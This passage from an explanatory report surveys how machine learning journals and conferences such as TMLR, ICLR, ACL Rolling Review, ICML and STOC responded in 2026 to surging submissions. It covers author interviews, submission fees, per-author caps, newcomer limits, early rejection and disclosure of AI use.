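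*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 31 researchers, most of them doctoral students. Each had 15 minutes to answer eight questions about one of their own papers and another 15 minutes to answer eight questions about a paper they did not know. They averaged 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the others. A randomly chosen score from the first group would be higher than one from the second about 90% of the time.

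This is good separation for a prototype, but the system would still misjudge many people. Payan and colleagues put the best false-positive rate at around 20%, so one in five real authors looked like someone who had not written the paper. Suppose TMLR interviewed 100 authors, 20 of whom did not understand their papers, and the system caught 18 of those 20. It would also flag 16 of the 80 who did understand, so nearly half of those flagged would be innocent. The 20 and the 18 are assumptions, but if fewer of the people interviewed were at fault, an even larger share of those flagged would be innocent.

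Three junior researchers scored lower on their own papers than on the unfamiliar ones. Three participants got questions that only a co-author could have answered, which is awkward for a journal that holds every author responsible for the whole paper. Another participant spent five minutes preparing an unfamiliar paper from a related field and scored 50.6, nearly the same as on their own. Participants got the unfamiliar paper a day ahead, but nothing depended on their score. Someone trying to publish an LLM's paper would have much more reason to study it. That might be acceptable to TMLR, since an author who studies the paper well enough to pass can at least answer questions about it. Payan and colleagues warn that a poor result does not prove a lack of understanding, so an editor should look at the answers before rejecting anyone. They also point out that someone who understands a paper can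 still have made up the data.

Under the December changes, each author will also have to write a sentence or two on how the paper fits their wider research plans. TMLR will publish these statements when it reveals the authors' names. The editors hope this will nudge people away from turning out one paper after another, though they don't intend to enforce it strictly.

They will also expect much more ambitious papers. TMLR already wanted a submission to go beyond a typical class project, and the editors will now apply that label to anything a researcher could do by giving an AI agent a few generic prompts. They suggest going further with, for example, laboratory experiments, studies with human subjects or large training runs, which are all easier for a well-funded group.

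This is a considerable change for TMLR. Its *Acceptance Criteria* had deliberately avoided the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel", and a modest result was enough if the evidence was sound and some researchers could learn something from the paper. From January, TMLR may reject such a paper because an AI agent could easily have produced it, even if the author can defend every line.

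## Submission caps, fees and early rejection, from IJCAI 2026 to ICML 2027

TMLR's editors can tighten the journal's rules whenever it gets too many submissions to handle, and they did so several times in 2026. Conference organizers have to set limits before they know how many papers will arrive. For 2026 and 2027, some conferences charged for submissions or capped them, and others looked for ways to reject more papers before full review. Kamath signed some of these rules and only shared news of others.

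### Fees and donations

The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) introduced a submission fee for its 2026 meeting, held jointly with the European conference ECAI. IJCAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025) set the fee at $100 per submission but waived it for "primary papers", whose authors appear on no other submission to the conference.

Kamath reported the fee on December 4, 2025, as a $100 charge per submission to pay reviewers. His report isn't evidence that he supports fees. The rule is milder than his summary suggests, because the fee is waived for a group of authors with only one paper between them.

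IJCAI's *Principles of Peer Review and Recognition* promises to spend all proceeds on rewarding responsible reviewers. IJCAI thinks many researchers give reviewing too little attention because they are under pressure to publish and get little recognition for it. Reviews are anonymous and scattered across many venues, so people also struggle to prove that they have reviewed.

The fee is too small to pay reviewers a reasonable wage. If three reviewers shared $100, each would get about $33 for several hours' work, and less if the fees also had to cover reviews of exempt papers. The fee might discourage bulk submission, but a group with 20 papers would pay only $2,000, a small sum for a well-funded laboratory.

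A fee can hurt researchers with little money, and IJCAI's waiver only partly addresses this. Suppose a supervisor writes one paper with each of three students. The group would owe $300 because all three papers share an author, even if each student submitted only one. Three students with no supervisor in common would owe nothing.

On December 19, 2025, Kamath appealed for donations to OpenReview. A few weeks earlier, the leak at ICLR 2026 had shown how much machine learning conferences depend on that one website. Donations to OpenReview pay for the software and staff that support reviewing, not for the reviews. Because donations are voluntary, a conference or company can rely on the site without contributing. A fee on every submission would provide steadier income, but the appeal doesn't show that Kamath wants one.

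### Rewarding and rating reviewers

Reviewers can also be rewarded with recognition. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, proposed digital badges that reviewers could display on their OpenReview or Google Scholar profiles. Ten of the fourteen major AI conferences they looked at already listed outstanding reviewers on their websites, but they thought few people outside the conferences noticed. Their evidence for badges comes from a higher education study, which found that badges increased participation and produced richer comments on discussion boards, a task quite different from reviewing a technical paper for a conference.

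To decide who deserves a badge, they would ask authors to rate their reviews. Authors tend to dislike reviewers who reject them, so the conference would release each review in two parts. Authors would first see the summary, the paper's strengths and the reviewer's questions, and would rate how well the reviewer had understood the paper and how constructive the questions were. They would see the weaknesses and the score only after their rating was final. Area chairs would see the rating along with the reviewer's average across other papers.

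Authors would also receive a review that the conference had openly generated with an LLM. They could compare it with the other reviews and flag any that looked machine-written. Kim, Lee and Lee hope this would deter reviewers from submitting LLM output as their own. Authors would have to justify each flag, because some would otherwise use flags to discredit a review they disliked.

Reviewers could try to win good ratings by writing long lists of strengths. The proposal counters this with a length limit and the argument that authors will mark down empty praise. That argument is doubtful, because researchers in Shah's trial preferred reviews padded with empty sentences. A more basic problem is that authors never rate the criticism, which is often the most useful part of a review. They also give their ratings before the discussion begins, so the scheme would miss the disappearing reviewers Kamath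 complained about.

### ICLR's limits on authors

ICLR 2027 limited each author to 20 submissions. Fewer than 0.2% of authors had exceeded that number the year before. None of them had more than 20 papers accepted, and many had acceptance rates well below the conference's average.

The limit could not have reduced submissions by much, because so few people were over it. If ICLR 2026 had 60,000 authors, at most 120 of them would have been over the limit. If each of those 120 had submitted 30 papers, with no overlap, the rule would have removed 1,200 papers, or 6% of submissions. These numbers are assumed and probably overstate the effect, because prolific authors often share papers. The chairs wanted the limit mainly to stop extreme spamming and to make a second rule, for newcomers, harder to get around.

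The chairs also wrote that 20 was not a reasonable number of papers, and that they found it hard to imagine one person contributing meaningfully to so many. In late November 2026, Kamath and Ravid Shwartz Ziv, another machine learning researcher, publicly discussed what a cap of 20 implies. The aggregator Digg gave the story the headline "ICLR 2027 chairs: A 20-paper cap doesn't make 20 submissions reasonable". The headline gives the chairs' position and is not evidence of Kamath's. TMLR's much stricter quota is better evidence of what he accepts, since he shares responsibility for it.

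ICLR's chairs thought a much lower cap would have been defensible. They decided against one because junior researchers in large groups often can't control which papers their supervisor expects to join, and a strict limit at short notice might have left them unable to submit. The same objection came up a decade earlier, when the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) planned a cap. Le Goues (2016), in *A reluctant ICSE submission cap post or, an exploration of primary sources*, pointed out that the vast majority of ICSE's authors were on only one submission, so they would have no paper at the conference if a prolific coauthor had to drop it.

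This is hard to avoid with a simple cap. A low limit shuts out people who have submitted very little, and a limit high enough to spare them affects almost nobody. TMLR's formula eases the problem by counting a paper less toward each author's limit when it has more authors. Le Goues was open to extra paperwork for people who submit in bulk, and also liked the idea of resubmitting a paper with its earlier reviews and a list of changes. That would help with papers that go from one conference to the next, which a single conference's cap doesn't count.

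### One paper for newcomers

ICLR's second rule, which probably affects more people, limits each author to one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. Of the ICLR 2026 papers with no author among the reviewers or chairs, about 40% had an author with several such papers. The rule would have allowed some of these roughly 1,600 papers, which made up 8% of submissions. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* contain the same limit, along with a general cap of 25 papers per author.

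ICLR conceded that its newcomer rule would hurt some good researchers, including established scientists from other fields who have never published at a conference on ICLR's list, and junior researchers with several good papers that earlier conferences rejected after poor reviews. The chairs judged that leaving things as they were would be worse for most authors.

They also admitted that the rule gives qualified researchers a reason to sell or trade "gift authorships", adding their names to papers they didn't work on. The general cap of 20 papers per person still leaves room for many of these. ICLR's *2027 Author Guidelines* don't allow anyone to add authors after the abstract deadline, so researchers have to arrange any gift authorship before then. ICLR's practice of publishing authors' names after review should help too, because anyone can then see whose name appears on an odd assortment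 of rejected papers. But people with no reputation in the field have less to lose from being named, and the practice also makes honest newcomers' rejections public.

Submissions to ICLR 2027 roughly tripled despite both limits, though the increase might have been larger without them. Limits on individual authors can't keep the total down if the number of authors keeps growing.

### A reviewer for every paper

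ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles reviewing for the main conferences on natural language processing, decided to limit the total instead. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) reported 17,087 submissions in May, up from 10,518 in January. Reviewers increased from 8,633 to 10,636 and qualified area chairs from 1,415 to 1,424. If every paper needed three reviews, each reviewer would have had to write almost five.

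ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) requires every paper to have a qualified person available to review or chair, starting in October 2026. One person can support at most two papers, which means up to ten reviews. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining reviewing capacity, and the organizers may desk-reject those that aren't selected. An author may appear on at most 20 submissions and be first author of at most five.

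The supporter doesn't have to be an author, but has to do the reviewing and vouch that the paper is ready for a leading conference. This makes gift authorship less necessary, because a senior researcher can help a newcomer openly without claiming credit for the work. If an emergency prevents the supporter from reviewing, they have to report it and find a replacement, or the organizers will reject every paper they supported or co-authored.

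| Venue | Most papers per author | Papers with no qualified reviewer among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2027 | 20 | One per author |
| CVPR 2027 | 25 | One per author |
| ACL Rolling Review, from October 2026 | 20, at most 5 as first author | An outside supporter or a lottery |

ACL Rolling Review considered giving newcomers one free submission, much as ICLR and CVPR do, but concluded that it didn't have enough reviewers. In May, 38% of papers came without a reviewer, and most of their authors had submitted only one paper, so a limit of one each would not have removed most of that load. ICLR has a larger share of newcomers with several papers, so its rule may help more there, but the chairs expected the number of papers without reviewers to grow.

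This system disadvantages newcomers who don't know anyone qualified to review. An isolated student's good paper may lose the lottery and go unread, while a weaker one from a well-connected group gets reviewed. ACL Rolling Review has broadened its definition of a qualified reviewer and plans to match newcomers with mentors. It also says that more volunteers would mean more places in the lottery. These measures help, but newcomers still depend on other people being willing to do extra work. The system does make the papers that get in less likely to go to overloaded reviewers.

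### Thin slices and unfinished papers

Submission caps apply equally to ten substantial papers and to one project cut into ten. ICML 2026 tried to address the second case with a rule on "thinly sliced contributions", meaning many papers with small variations on the same theme. Agarwal and colleagues, the program chairs, announced the rule, and Kamath did not sign the announcement. ICML treated all of an author's submissions as prior work. If two were on related topics, each had to cite and discuss the other, and the authors had to supply anonymized copies. If the authors didn't comply, ICML could reject the papers involved or all of their submissions.

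Researchers often have good reasons to write several papers on one subject, and it isn't always clear when two topics are related. The rule handles this fairly well because it requires authors to disclose related papers but doesn't forbid them. A reviewer who can see the companion paper can judge how much the submission adds. If the companion isn't cited, the reviewer is unlikely to learn of it, since the authors' names are hidden, so the organizers have to look for undisclosed overlaps themselves.

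The program chairs also asked authors with several submissions to rank them. If reviewers' scores differed greatly from the ranking, ICML would flag the paper for its area chair. This uses authors' knowledge of how their own papers compare, which they know better than anyone else.

Conferences ask for abstracts before full papers so that they can start finding reviewers, and some authors register a vague abstract to hold a place for unfinished work. ICML warned in its 2026 call for papers that it might remove papers with "placeholder" abstracts that the authors later substantially rewrote. ICLR 2027 set its abstract deadline only five days before the full-paper deadline, which leaves little time to do the research in between.

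Kamath has also posted about ICLR 2027 submissions with placeholder results, like those on Shah's list. These are more serious. If authors admit in a caption that the numbers are invented, organizers could find and reject the paper quickly, with little risk of being unfair. But once authors know that organizers are searching for these captions, careless ones may delete the caption and keep the numbers, leaving reviewers with no warning. ICML's plan for 2026 to give authors LLM feedback on their drafts shortly before the deadline might help honest authors notice what they had left unfinished, but it would not prevent deliberate fabrication.

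### Rejecting papers before full review

ICML 2027 will combine early screening with submission caps and disclosure of AI use, under the rules that Kamath signed. Smaller conferences already reject some papers early. SaTML, a conference on security and machine learning, set its 2027 paper deadline for September 29, 2026, and its early rejections for November 4, according to IEEE SaTML (2026). Authors whose papers pass the first round get a discussion and revision period, then a decision on December 16. Those rejected early find out six weeks sooner and can submit elsewhere, and reviewers can spend the discussion period on papers that might be accepted.

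An October 2026 proposal would go much further and have area chairs desk-reject about half of the papers they handle. At three reviews per paper, a conference the size of ICLR 2027 would need 90,000 fewer reviews, a saving that no other measure here would match as quickly.

It would move some of that work to the area chairs, however. ICLR 2026 had about 12 submissions for each area chair. With 60,000 submissions and the same number of area chairs, each would have about 37 to read before deciding which 18 or so to reject. According to ICLR's chairs, a reviewer has to judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims, which can take a huge amount of work, and whether the finding matters, which is subjective. An area chair with 37 papers would have little time to check the evidence, so most early rejections, apart from those for obvious errors, would depend on one person's opinion of whether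 the paper was important.

Even a fairly good screen would reject many papers that would otherwise get in. ICML 2026 accepted about 6,700 papers. If area chairs had wrongly screened out one in ten of those, they would have rejected about 670, more than the 497 that Agarwal and colleagues rejected over reviewers' use of LLMs. The screened-out papers' authors would have had no reviews to learn from and no chance to respond.

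The best reply is that reviewers also make many mistakes in full review, and probably make more when overloaded. Area chairs would also only have to identify the half of papers least likely to be accepted, which is easier than picking the best quarter. This is a good argument for rejecting clearly hopeless papers early, but a weaker one for rejecting a fixed half, because area chairs with stronger batches will have to reject papers they would rather send to reviewers. Asking a second area chair to confirm each rejection would catch some errors with modest extra work.

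### STOC's named authors and videos

STOC, the theory conference, is much smaller, with about 800 submissions in each of the past two years. It expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new limits. STOC limits each author to five submissions so that its 99-member program committee can keep discussing papers properly.

It also gave up anonymity. Authors put their names on their submissions, and the organizers post every paper publicly. They hope people will stand behind their work and submit complete papers, not drafts rushed to meet the deadline. Naming authors also makes it easier to find reviewers without conflicts of interest. However, reviewers may favor famous authors, a bias that double-blind reviewing is meant to prevent.

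Posting the papers publicly also lets reviewers give them to an LLM without breaking confidentiality. STOC allows everyone to use LLMs, but expects authors and reviewers to disclose how they used AI. It suggests that every paper include a paragraph on this, even if the authors used none. A missing paragraph doesn't necessarily mean that anything was hidden, but the organizers still depend on people being honest.

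Finally, at least one author of each paper has to explain it in a video. This is close to Kamath's idea of a duty to defend one's results. It is a weaker test than Shah's conversations with TMLR authors, because an author can read out an explanation that an LLM wrote, and reviewers can't ask the author follow-up questions. But a video needs no scheduling, and the committee can watch it if they suspect that the authors don't understand an AI-generated paper. At ten minutes each, videos for 60,000 papers would total 10,000 hours, though reviewers would need to watch only those for papers they doubted.
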